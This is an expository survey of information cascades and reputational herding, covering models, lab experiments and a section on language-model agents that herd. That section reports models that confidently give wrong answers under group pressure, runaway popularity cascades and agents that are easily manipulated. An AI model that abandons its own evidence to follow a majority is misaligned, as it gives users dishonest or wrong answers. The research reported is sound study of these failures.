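Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) found the exact condition for the expected number of wrong answers to be finite, a property they call efficient learning. Brandl and colleagues restate the condition using F(x), the probability that a person's own evidence leaves their belief below x. Learning is efficient if and only if the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite, at least when signals are symmetric between the two truths. For the unbounded scores, F(x) equals x, and the integral of 1/x is infinite, so learning is not efficient. With those scores, one person in fifty is at least 99 percent sure of one answer or the other from their own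 evidence alone. Within the symmetric beta family, the standard family of distributions to which the scores belong, learning is efficient only if such people are more common than that.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of unbounded signals, an organiser cannot make inefficient learning efficient by choosing what each person hears about earlier answers. Vaguer summaries would make people's choices reveal more of their own evidence, but people would also make more mistakes. Subsidies for going against the majority can work, because they lead people to act on weaker contrary evidence, which makes joining the majority despite the subsidy more informative. The organiser must be ready to keep offering large subsidies indefinitely, but the amount actually paid out can be arbitrarily small because few people take the unpopular side.

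Slow learning can look the same as no learning. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, no data could distinguish signals that are very rarely decisive from signals that never are, so they regard the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience. The theorem separates the two cases sharply, but a panel of ten or a field of five hundred is too small to show the difference. At that scale, learning depends on how often someone has private evidence strong enough to contradict the majority.

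### Which assumptions fit experts

That frequency probably varies a good deal between fields. A mathematician may find a counterexample that settles a question whatever her colleagues think, and because she can show it to them, the model no longer describes her situation. A doctor's memory of a few dozen patients could hardly justify overruling a hundred colleagues. Forecasts about unprecedented events seem closer to the doctor's case, since it is hard to imagine a private observation that would make one forecaster nearly certain.

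Strong evidence also has to be worth looking for. *Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) studies people who must bear a cost to become informed and do so only if what they learn might change their action. When few actions are available, learning is complete only if, for every cost above zero, some people can obtain, for less than that cost, evidence that could overturn the record. Few experts can check an established result with so little effort. A referee who would need a month to re-derive a result that three colleagues have accepted will probably accept it too, even if the work could have exposed an error.

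The models also mostly assume that people share the same aims. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* covers people who want different things as well, and a lecture summary of that work gives the example of Texas drivers, 70 percent of whom are going to Houston and 30 percent to Dallas. The Houston drivers should take the high road in one state of the world and the low road in the other, and the Dallas drivers should do the reverse. At some intermediate belief, the share of cars on the high road can be the same in both states. Newcomers then learn nothing from the traffic, so drivers keep relying on their own signals and no herd forms. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning, and it can happen even with unbounded signals. It could also affect expert votes if, for example, some advisers recommend a drug when they think it is safe and others, with opposite priorities, recommend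 it when they think it is risky. In that case, persistent disagreement would not prove that the evidence is balanced.

A long run of agreement can correct itself only if experts also interpret dissent correctly, which requires them to know roughly how good other people's evidence can be. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss people who know the quality of their own evidence but not of anyone else's, and who guard against the worst case. Such people hesitate to contradict the majority because they fear it may be very well informed, so cascades can occur even with unbounded signals.

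The assumption that each person receives one signal and acts once fits working researchers least well. Researchers run new studies and revise their views. Brandl and colleagues point out that a continuing supply of private signals is enough for eventual learning, even among people who never observe one another. A panel that meets for an afternoon has no such supply, but a research field does as long as its members still think the question is worth studying after most of their colleagues have agreed on an answer.

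## Sudden onset and sudden reversal

Suppose the first two specialists say yes, a thousand more follow them, and p is 0.7. Someone then publishes one unfavourable signal that is no better than the evidence any specialist already had.

The thousand followers added nothing to the public belief, so the odds that the treatment works are still 49 to 9. The published signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, reducing them to 7 to 3. If the next specialist has a favourable signal, she says yes and the cascade resumes. If her signal is unfavourable, the odds are even and she says no under the tie rule. Her answer therefore depends on her own signal, which has not been true of any specialist since the second.

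If the specialist says no, the count is tied and the sequence starts over. The published signal leads the group to switch to the right answer 59 percent of the time when the treatment is useless, and to switch wrongly about 5 percent of the time when the treatment works. If all 1,002 specialists had answered from their own evidence alone, the right answer would typically have led by about 400, and one more signal would have made no difference.

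Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one signal, of the kind each person receives privately, would have some chance of making the next person's choice depend on their own signal again. The definition requires only a chance because the published signal might agree with the majority.

Cascades are fragile because the public belief stops changing as soon as it outweighs a single signal. When p is 0.7, it stops at 84.5 percent, only one signal past the 70 percent above which specialists ignore their own evidence. A cascade brings people near the borderline between two choices and keeps them there, so a small shock can cause a large shift. In other theories of conformity, as Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992, a small shock has that effect only if people happen to be near the borderline.

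### Arrivals who break a cascade

A better-informed specialist can also break the cascade, but only if her precision is above 84.5 percent. Suppose everyone knows it is 90 percent. If she says no, the public belief falls to 38 percent and the next specialist uses his own signal. If she says yes, the consensus becomes much firmer. The belief rises to 98 percent, and it would then take four published unfavourable signals to make an ordinary specialist's evidence matter again.

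Someone whose aims are known to differ from everyone else's can have a similar effect without better evidence. For example, a cautious specialist might say yes only when she is at least 90 percent sure. If the cascade has left her 84.5 percent sure, a favourable signal would raise that to 93 percent and an unfavourable one would lower it to 70 percent, so others can infer her signal from her answer.

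Dissenters can help even if nobody can identify them. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) studies a sequence of people in which an occasional person ignores everyone else and answers from their own signal. The others know only how common such people are. If each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, seven in ten of these people will contradict a wrong consensus and only three in ten will contradict a correct one, so the others can gradually tell from the number of dissents whether the consensus is correct.

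These people must become rarer along the line, because they often give wrong answers themselves, but if they become rare too quickly, a wrong cascade can last forever. Ideally, the chance that the person in place t is one of them is proportional to 1/t, and the error rate then also falls in proportion to 1/t. At a precision of 0.7, the formula implies about 110 such people among the first thousand and only about 55 among the next nine thousand. The thousandth person would be wrong roughly 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent in the basic model. Peres and colleagues note that a wrong cascade can persist if the dissenters are only mildly overconfident and still give some weight to other people's answers.

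### Who pays to check a consensus

Public news often exists only because someone paid to produce it. In *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026), each person can buy a public check before answering. The check can prove that the treatment works but not that it is useless, so a failed check is usually inconclusive. A successful checker also wins a prize, such as credit for the discovery.

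Suppose the consensus is that the treatment does not work, at odds of 49 to 9. A specialist with a favourable signal thinks it has a 30 percent chance of working. If the check finds proof half the time when the treatment works, it has a 15 percent chance of success. She will pay for it only if it costs less than 15 percent of the combined value of the prize and of being right. If it costs more, she does not check, and neither does anyone after her, because they face the same calculation. The consensus is fragile by the formal definition, but it may last forever because the evidence that would break it never appears.

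The two motives for checking are strongest at different levels of confidence. A check improves a person's answer most when they are nearly undecided, and not at all when they would keep their answer even after a failed check. The expected prize grows as they become more confident that there is something to find. People may therefore check when they are undecided and again when they are very confident, but not in between.

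A failed check can strengthen the belief it was meant to test. Suppose observers initially think a treatment is 50 percent likely to work, and only specialists with favourable signals find the check worthwhile. When one of them runs it, observers infer that her signal was favourable and become 70 percent confident that the treatment works. If the check then fails, their confidence falls to 54 percent, which is still above the initial 50 percent.

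Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that only a finite number of checks take place, provided that a successful check is conclusive and the cost of checking does not approach zero. If the treatment is useless, repeated failures eventually make further checks look like a waste of money. If it works, a check may prove it, but the checks may also stop before that happens.

### When more public information does harm

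Suppose that before anyone speaks, an agency publishes a report that has an 80 percent chance of being right. No specialist's own signal can outweigh it, so they all repeat its conclusion and are right 80 percent of the time. Without the report, the first four specialists would have been less accurate, but everyone from the fifth onwards would have been more accurate, approaching 84.5 percent. If the agency instead publishes the same report after a cascade has begun, long-run accuracy rises to about 90 percent, because the early specialists have already revealed some of their own evidence.

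Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a principle of countervailing adjustment, in which better-informed people reveal less of their own evidence to those behind them. Their survey cites work by Le, Subramanian and Berry (2016) in which more precise online reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely. An accurate, favourable review of one product can stop buyers from trying a better one.

### When the truth itself can change

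A cascade can also break because people suspect that the facts have changed. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 10 percent chance that the correct choice is redrawn at random after a hundred people have chosen. The redraw gives the same answer half the time, so the correct choice changes with a probability of only 5 percent. Yet the group switches to the other choice a little over 9.35 percent of the time, because the doubt makes the next person use their own signal and the group then settles again based on a few signals. Some of the extra switches correct an old mistake and others introduce a new one.

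A doubt this small breaks a cascade only if private signals are very precise. Under the example's coin-toss rule, p must be above about 0.89. In the hospital example, where p is 0.7, the same doubt would lower the public belief only from 84.5 to 81 percent, and everyone would keep saying yes.

Small doubts can add up, though. If there is a 1 percent chance of a fresh draw of the truth before each specialist's turn, the public belief slips to about 70 percent after 54 specialists have copied the consensus. The fifty-fifth then goes back to using her own signal. The survey describes work by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) showing that cascades are temporary when the truth keeps changing in this way. In a field where the facts change quickly, an old consensus should therefore carry less weight than a recent one of the same size.

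### When people choose when to speak

So far the specialists have spoken in a fixed order. If they can choose when to speak, each has a reason to wait and learn from the others, although waiting also has a disadvantage.

Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, analyses people who know how good their own information is but not how good anyone else's is. Those with the best information have the least to gain from waiting, so they are the least willing to wait. Everyone stays silent until the best-informed person acts. The others then know that her information is better than theirs, and they all follow at once. An observer would see a long silence followed by a sudden rush of agreement based on one person's information.

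Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected part of this result. The first move sets off a cascade only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, but people still delay strategically.

In Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), waiting can also end in a collapse. Some firms privately receive an opportunity to invest. More firms receive one when conditions are good, so an opportunity is itself a favourable signal. In an example with two firms, good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each firm has a 70 percent chance of receiving an opportunity in good conditions and a 30 percent chance in bad ones. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, and profits made a period later are worth 10 percent less.

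A firm with an opportunity expects a profit of 0.1 from investing immediately. It would do better to wait and watch if its rival were certain to invest at the first chance, but if both always waited, neither would learn anything. In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity therefore invests immediately with a probability of about 78 percent. If both have opportunities, there is about a 5 percent chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as bad news and never invests, even though the chance of good conditions given both their signals is 84.5 percent.

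According to Ohio State University lecture notes on the model, when there are many firms, very few invest at first, until their choices reveal enough to set off a surge or a collapse in investment. The firms as a group gain nothing from being able to watch one another, because the cost of delay cancels the benefit. If delay costs very little, they almost never invest by mistake, but they can still fail to invest when conditions are good.

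### Testing whether cascades are fragile

*Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2009) tested the prediction on 96 students in Strasbourg. Students in one line guessed in turn which of two urns the computer had selected, using private signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Students in a second line saw the first line's guesses and had better signals, which were right four-fifths of the time. If everyone reasoned as the model assumes, students in the second line should always have followed their own signals, however many identical guesses came before.

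Students with better signals that contradicted a cascade went against it only about a third of the time. They did so at least half the time when one guess led by three or fewer, but only 15 percent of the time when they had seen five or more identical guesses. In a second experiment, the students were also paid for stating accurate probabilities. Their confidence kept rising as the run of identical guesses grew longer, much as if every earlier student had guessed from their own signal alone. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt, cascades collapsed in only 5 of 13 cases where students saw several draws that contradicted the cascade.

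This resistance was reasonable. After two identical guesses, only 64 percent of students with weaker, contradictory signals joined the majority, so later guesses still carried information. The students with better signals were right 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for hypothetical players who followed the theory. A long run of agreement is stronger evidence when some people in it would have dissented if their own signals had contradicted the majority (see "Laboratory tests on people and on language models"). The prediction that one ordinary signal can overturn the agreement of a thousand people therefore depends on the audience knowing that nearly all of them were copying.

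### Small misreadings of other people

Learning can also be fragile because slight misunderstandings of other people can lead to large errors. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study a large population whose members start with private signals and then repeatedly observe the choices of people they meet at random. Those choices depend on tastes or attitudes to risk as well as on beliefs. If people know how these traits are distributed, they learn the truth. If they are wrong about the distribution, even by an arbitrarily small amount, they can all become certain of the same answer whatever the truth is.

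Suppose doctors slightly overestimate how cautious their colleagues are. They see more prescriptions than they expected, conclude that the drug is better than they had thought, and prescribe it more. Other doctors see those prescriptions and draw the same conclusion. Beliefs settle only when the share of doctors prescribing matches what everyone expects, and where they settle can depend entirely on the misunderstanding and not on the drug's quality. Doctors' early private evidence could have corrected the error, but it counts for less as they see more of their colleagues' prescriptions.

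A cascade leaves people 84.5 percent sure, so one more signal still matters to them, whereas people who had become certain would be much harder to persuade. A misunderstanding is most dangerous when the truth can take many values, such as a drug's exact level of safety. A small enough misunderstanding does no harm when the list of possible answers is fixed and finite.

*Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts the findings of Frick and colleagues with two more reassuring results: Bohren and Hauser (2021) found that learning survives minor errors, and Arieli and colleagues (2023) found that people can do better if they slightly underrate others' evidence. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption in the more robust models that keeps beliefs tied to the truth. But *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) finds that tiny errors about which earlier choices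 people get to see can also destroy learning, because observers may read a missing choice as a definite one.

### Agreement that new evidence does not shake

Sanctions keep a group in agreement differently. Suppose a specialist who says a treatment is useless incurs a penalty half as large as the value of being right. She will say so only if she is more than 75 percent sure. If the penalty is as large as the value of being right, she will never say so, whatever the evidence. One published signal may therefore persuade her that the treatment is useless while she continues to say that it works.

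Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that sanctions, a preference for conformity and direct benefits from doing what others do produce rigid agreement, which becomes more robust the longer it lasts. They allowed one exception, based on work by the economist Timur Kuran, in which a small shift can, under particular conditions, bring down behaviour that sanctions had enforced (see "Concealed opinions and availability cascades in public beliefs about risk").

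One might try to identify a cascade by publishing modest contrary evidence and seeing whether opinion changes. A quick reversal would be evidence against the explanation that experts agreed because dissent was strongly penalized. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because the Strasbourg students rarely went against a long run of matching choices even though they faced no penalty for dissent.

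## Laboratory tests on people and on language models

In 1997, Anderson and Holt ran the first experiment to document information cascades. Because they gave participants their private evidence, they could tell whether someone who agreed with the others had set that evidence aside. An outsider who watches a doctor agree with her colleagues can't tell whether she has done the same.

### Guessing an urn

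The experiment used two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenter threw a die to choose an urn, without showing the participants which one. Six students then took turns in a random order. Each privately drew one ball, put it back and guessed the urn. The others heard the guess but did not see the ball. A right guess earned $2 and a wrong one earned nothing.

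The ball is a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, so the basic model predicts that a cascade starts when one option leads by two guesses, and that one cascade in five is wrong.

*Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reanalyzes 45 rounds of these data. In 64 percent of the rounds, one urn got two guesses ahead and every later student guessed that urn too. In another 27 percent, a cascade began but someone broke it. Students whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, compared with nearly 5 percent of those whose ball agreed with it.

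Only the students whose ball contradicted the earlier guesses test the theory, because the others would have made the same guess without copying anyone. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to test whether cascades come from Bayesian reasoning. They found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

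Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured what people would have done with a different signal. Signals could take any value in a range, and before seeing their own, participants stated which values would lead them to choose each option. Someone who names the same option for every possible value is in a cascade, not merely part of a herd.

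Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), mentioned in *Learning Through Imitation*'s review of the experiments, ran a version in which participants could buy a private signal for a small fee. In theory, only the first person should buy one. The second can infer that signal from the first person's guess, and buying another of equal strength wouldn't improve his chances because it could at most produce a tie. Participants nevertheless bought too many signals. Kübler and Weizsäcker concluded that people follow only short chains of reasoning. They can work out what one guess reveals about one ball, but are much less reliable at working out what the second person inferred from the first.

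Nearly all of these participants were students. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) gave a similar task to professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and concluded from more than 1,500 decisions that the professionals judged the quality of public information better than students did. This advantage may not carry over to doctors or physicists, because traders interpret other people's choices for a living.

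### What happens in longer lines

Lines of six people are too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 lines of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. The balls indicated the correct urn either five-ninths or two-thirds of the time, and students earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one.

In every line, one urn got two guesses ahead at some point, but the agreement lasted to the end in only 25 lines. The 56 lines with 40 students and the weaker signals averaged seven or eight cascades, each about two guesses long, and none of these cascades lasted to the end.

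When students broke a cascade, their own ball contradicted the majority 84 percent of the time, so the next student could learn something from the break. The next cascade was wrong in less than 6 percent of cases after a correct cascade broke, and right in more than 21 percent after a wrong one broke.

When a wrong cascade broke, it was therefore still much more likely to form again around the same wrong urn than to switch to the right one. Guesses became more accurate along the line because cascades broke often, giving many chances to switch, and the switches led to the right urn more often than to the wrong one. Students who had drawn a misleading ball guessed more accurately the later their turn came, whereas in the basic model accuracy stops improving after the first few people.

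### How much it takes to overrule one's own evidence

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. This provided enough decisions to estimate how often a player's own signal was wrong in a given situation, such as when the player's ball contradicted three matching guesses. The estimate accounts for earlier players' mistakes, so their unreliability can't excuse a player's choice.

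A player who wants to be right should abandon their own signal once it is more likely wrong than right, that is, when the odds against it are above 1 to 1. The average player did so only when the odds were above 2 to 1. When following the others was the better choice, most players did not. They earned 53 percent of what they could have earned in those situations, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly better than choosing at random.

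The 2-to-1 threshold would also explain a pattern in the long lines. The table's middle column gives the odds that a signal is wrong after two guesses that contradict it, assuming each guess revealed the guesser's ball.

| Signal precision | Odds that a contradictory signal is wrong | Lines of 20 in which the first cascade lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 116 |
| 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 12 of 90 |
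| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The basic model predicts a lasting cascade in nearly every row of the table. It predicts well only in the last row, where the odds are clearly above 2 to 1. That row comes from a single extra session, so it deserves less weight than the others.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Estimation error could therefore make rational players look irrational. According to the review *Learning Through Imitation*, Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors used a larger dataset and a modified method and still found that people give their own signals too much weight, though by less than Weizsäcker had thought. The review also cites De Filippis and colleagues (2022), who found the overweighting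 only when a person's signal conflicts with what others have done.

This stubbornness hurts the individual but helps those who choose later. Goeree and colleagues estimate that their students gave their own ball the weight of about two and a half balls. Specialists who did the same would ignore their own evidence only after a lead of three, instead of two. If p is 0.7 and everyone knows that the others behave this way, an average of 6.4 people would reveal their signals before a cascade starts, up from 3.4. The cascade would then be correct 92.7 percent of the time instead of 84.5 percent.

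Agreement among such people is also stronger evidence than in the basic model. The Strasbourg students set aside a contradictory signal only 64 percent of the time after two matching guesses. If the hospital board's specialists did the same from the third speaker on, ten yeses would justify odds of about 22 to 1 that the treatment works. The odds would be 5 to 1 in the basic model and 4,800 to 1 if the ten answers were independent.

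### Counting copies as evidence

People can also make the opposite error and treat every earlier answer as independent. Eyster and Rabin analysed this error in a 2010 paper and called it naive herding. It is most harmful where the standard theory predicts that people will learn, such as when everyone states an exact percentage.

Suppose that the specialists state percentages, p is 0.7, the first two have unfavourable signals, and everyone after them has a favourable one. The first says 30 percent. The second combines her signal with his own and says about 16 percent. A rational third specialist would know that the second answer already includes the first, and would say 30 percent. A naive one counts the first answer as one unfavourable signal and the second as two more, subtracts his own favourable signal, and says 16 percent. If the fourth naively does the same with all three earlier answers,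 he says 3 percent, and the fifth says 0.1 percent.

The fifth specialist is almost certain that the treatment is useless, even though three of the five signals so far have been favourable. After ten specialists, the true evidence favours the treatment by about 160 to 1, yet the stated confidence that it is useless is still growing, because each new answer roughly doubles the weight of the earliest signals.

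Bohren (2016) studied what happens when people misjudge how many of the choices they see are copied. If they greatly underestimate copying, a wrong belief can become entrenched even though enough public information arrives to correct it. If they greatly overestimate it, they discount other people's choices so heavily that their beliefs never settle. Bohren found that people learn the truth if they have a roughly correct idea of how much others copy.

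Naive herding is hard to detect with the standard urn task because it changes how confident players are but not which urn they choose. The Strasbourg students' rising confidence is consistent with naive herding, but some of the increase was justified because not everyone was copying.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) designed a clearer test, which *Learning Through Imitation* also describes. Four people guessed at the same time, then another four guessed after seeing the first group's guesses, and so on. Everyone in the second group drew on the same first four guesses, so someone in the third group who adds up all the earlier guesses counts those first four many times. The right response is sometimes to move one's own estimate away from an earlier guess, as with the six specialists who all said 70 percent. Participants rarely did this. On average, they would have done better to rely only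 on their own signals.

In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues tested the two errors against each other. Participants took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing earlier statements and a private signal. The results fitted a model in which people are overconfident about their own signals, but not the model in which they overlook repeated information in earlier statements.

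The difference in experimental design may explain the disagreement. When people speak one at a time and state exact beliefs, the latest statement already sums up the earlier ones, so a listener who relies mainly on it avoids most of the double counting. When four people speak at once, no single answer sums up the others. Expert opinion often resembles the second case, because readers see several verdicts from people who had read some of the same earlier verdicts.

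### Seeing the guesses as well as the evidence

If everyone can see all the evidence, other people's conclusions should add no information. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma, Strack and Tamuz tested this in *Learning Through Imitation*, with 606 participants across all versions of the experiment. In the main versions, groups of eight guessed the majority colour of an urn over twenty rounds. Each round, every participant received a new ball, which matched the majority colour 60 percent of the time. In one version, participants saw everyone's balls, and in another they also saw everyone's past guesses.

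Participants who also saw the guesses were right about 5 percent more often. Some needed the help, since about one in six failed to name the more common colour after seeing just eight balls. When the tally of balls was fairly close, 73 percent of those who saw only the balls chose the colour that was ahead, compared with 79 percent of those who also saw the guesses. When the tally was lopsided, participants hardly relied on the guesses. They seem to have used them to check their arithmetic, mainly when it was hard.

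This is a reason to let experts hear one another's conclusions when they have already shared their data. The benefit may depend on group size, since an earlier experiment with pairs (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2020) found no significant difference.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which the balls were private. Participants who saw the others' guesses did better than those who saw only their own balls, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. The larger groups did better when the balls were public. The finding on group size with private balls agrees with theoretical work by Harel and colleagues (2021), in which adding people to a group that sees only actions barely speeds up its learning in the long run.

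### Language models that see one another's answers

Software developers increasingly build systems in which several language models read one another's output, and researchers have begun to run experiments on groups of models. Many of these experiments use tasks with no right answer or give the models no private evidence, so they can show a tendency to agree but not a cascade in the sense of the 1992 papers.

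De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how far models follow a majority when they see their peers' opinions. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a similar task in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and received no reward for agreeing.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) restates a simple curve that describes this tendency. Let m be the share of peers holding one option minus the share holding the other. An agent picks the first option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60 percent of peers hold an option, m is 0.2. With β at 1, an agent picks that option about 60 percent of the time, so a small majority stays about the same size. With β at 3, the agent picks it 77 percent of the time, and the majority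 grows. A group therefore reaches consensus only if β is above 1.

De Marzo and Castellano found that the majority's pull weakens as groups get larger, until consensus becomes practically impossible. This size limit grows exponentially with a model's language ability, and for the most advanced models of the time it exceeded the size of a typical informal human group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* repeated the test on six models with the same prompt and traced the limit to perception. The models followed a 75 to 25 majority at every group size, but as the group grew they became worse at telling which side was ahead when the split was narrow.

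Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that *Science Advances* has published the work on spontaneous consensus and that two later preprints examine its risks. *Conformity and social impact on AI agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) concerns pressure on individual answers, and *Conformity generates collective misalignment in AI agents societies* (De Marzo and colleagues, 2026) concerns the values that groups adopt. In one test, models that had done very well alone on a simple visual task confidently gave wrong answers under the kind of group pressure that psychologists studied in people seventy years ago. A test with a scripted majority measures how readily a model abandons its own evidence, but not what happens when the majority consists of other models that are also adjusting their answers.

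### A popularity experiment with thirteen models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let the majority form by itself. They copied the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds", some of which showed earlier download counts.

Hashemi and colleagues used 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Gemma 3 4B, and created 12,960 agents from each. Every agent had an invented persona with its own musical tastes. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world of 1,440 agents, the agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight more worlds of the same size, they saw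 the counts and the songs were sorted from most to least recommended.

Every model made different choices when it could see counts than when it chose independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The models' average divergence was nine times that of the people in the Music Lab when only counts were visible, and four times when songs were also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the sorted worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

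People recovered from early accidents more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds that displayed counts, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. In the model worlds, popularity moved closer in some and further away in others, and the average change in the sorted worlds was near zero.

More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than any of the 13 models tested, so they may herd less on this task. However, models that were less susceptible to herding did not necessarily correct themselves.

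The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the models only read lyrics. Songs also have no correct ranking, so the experiment yields no error rate. Agents built from one model are also much more alike than a panel of specialists. When the agents chose independently, two random halves of the population gave nearly identical results, so their agreement may reflect shared training even without copying.

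NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarizes a study in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. Because the agents gained directly from matching, their agreement is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than learning from others.

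In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far a post would spread, provided they covered its response to both the number of accounts it followed and the fraction of them that had shared the post. In that literature, "cascade" means the spread of a post, whether or not anyone has ignored private evidence.

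Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) is closer to the hospital board example, because its agents had to find a right answer from information scattered among them. According to a Chinese account, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* by 冷眸 (2026), most groups struggled to combine what their members privately knew. The best reached only about 85 percent accuracy, lower than a single agent with all the information. Making the agents more sceptical of one another did not solve the problem, because they also dismissed dissenters who were right, while more trusting agents were easier to manipulate.

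## Experts who follow others to protect their reputation

In the basic model, people care only about being right. Real experts also want employers, clients and colleagues to think they are good at their jobs, which can give them a reason to agree with earlier experts. This is called reputational herding.

An expert in an information cascade believes what she says because the earlier answers persuaded her, but one who herds to protect his reputation may privately believe the opposite of what he says. Agreeing with the others earns him a good reputation whether or not their answer is correct. Others object only to apparent incompetence, not to dissent itself, so his motive also differs from fear of punishment (see "Concealed opinions and availability cascades in public beliefs about risk").

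### The second adviser's problem

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled this motive two years before the cascade papers appeared. Two managers who care only about what evaluators think of their ability decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or less able, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Evaluators see both decisions, later learn whether the investment was good, and revise their opinion of each manager.

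The model's central assumption is that able managers see parts of the same truth, while less able managers see unrelated noise. Two able managers therefore tend to receive the same signal, even when an unpredictable event makes that signal wrong. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through a simplified version in which two able managers always receive the same signal.

The case of the managers can also be applied to the hospital board's specialists. Suppose that half of the specialists are able and have signals that are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half have signals that are right only 50 percent of the time. The average precision is then 70 percent, as before, and the treatment is again equally likely to work or be useless.

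The first specialist does best by following her signal, because the answer it favors is more likely to be right. If her answer proves right, evaluators raise their estimate of the probability that she is able from 50 to 64 percent, and if it proves wrong, they lower it to 17 percent.

Suppose she says yes and the second specialist has an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel, so he thinks the treatment is as likely to work as not. The table shows the probability evaluators will assign to his being able if they take his answer as a true report of his signal.

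| Second specialist's answer | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, agreeing with the first | 66% | 33% |
| No, contradicting her | 60% | 7% |

He expects a reputation of about 50 percent if he agrees with her and 33 percent if he contradicts her, so he says yes. Being wrong alone hurts his reputation far more than being wrong along with her, an effect economists call sharing the blame. Two able specialists never disagree in this model, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is less able, and observers suspect the one who was wrong. When both are wrong, they may both be able and have had the same bad luck.

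Evaluators can work out that the second specialist would have said yes with either signal, so they learn nothing from his answer and leave his reputation at 50 percent. That is still better than the 33 percent he could expect from dissenting. The third specialist and everyone after him are in the same position. Ten yeses would then rest on the first specialist's signal alone and justify odds of only 7 to 3, compared with 49 to 9 in an ordinary cascade.

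The second specialist may even say yes when he thinks the answer is no. If the treatment had only a 35 percent chance of working before anyone saw evidence, the first specialist would still say yes after a favourable signal. If the second then saw an unfavourable signal, he would be 65 percent sure that the treatment is useless, but he would expect a reputation of 45 percent if he agreed with the first and 41 percent if he said what he believed.

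### What remains without correlated signals

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding in their model required able people's signals to be correlated. If the signals are independent, the second specialist's reputation depends only on whether his own answer proves right, rising to 64 percent if it does and falling to 17 percent if it doesn't. When the treatment is equally likely to work or fail, either answer gives him an expected reputation of 40 percent, so he has no reason to copy the first specialist.

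Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this result also depends on Scharfstein and Stein's assumption that advisers learn nothing about their own ability from their signals alone. In the hospital example, that holds only if the treatment starts at exactly even odds. If it starts with a 51 percent chance of working, a second specialist whose signal cancels the first one's yes still thinks the treatment is slightly more likely to work than not, so he says yes. In a long enough line of such specialists, herding is certain. Ottaviani and Sørensen also give an example with three possible signals, one of them uninformative, in which the second adviser copies the first despite even starting odds.

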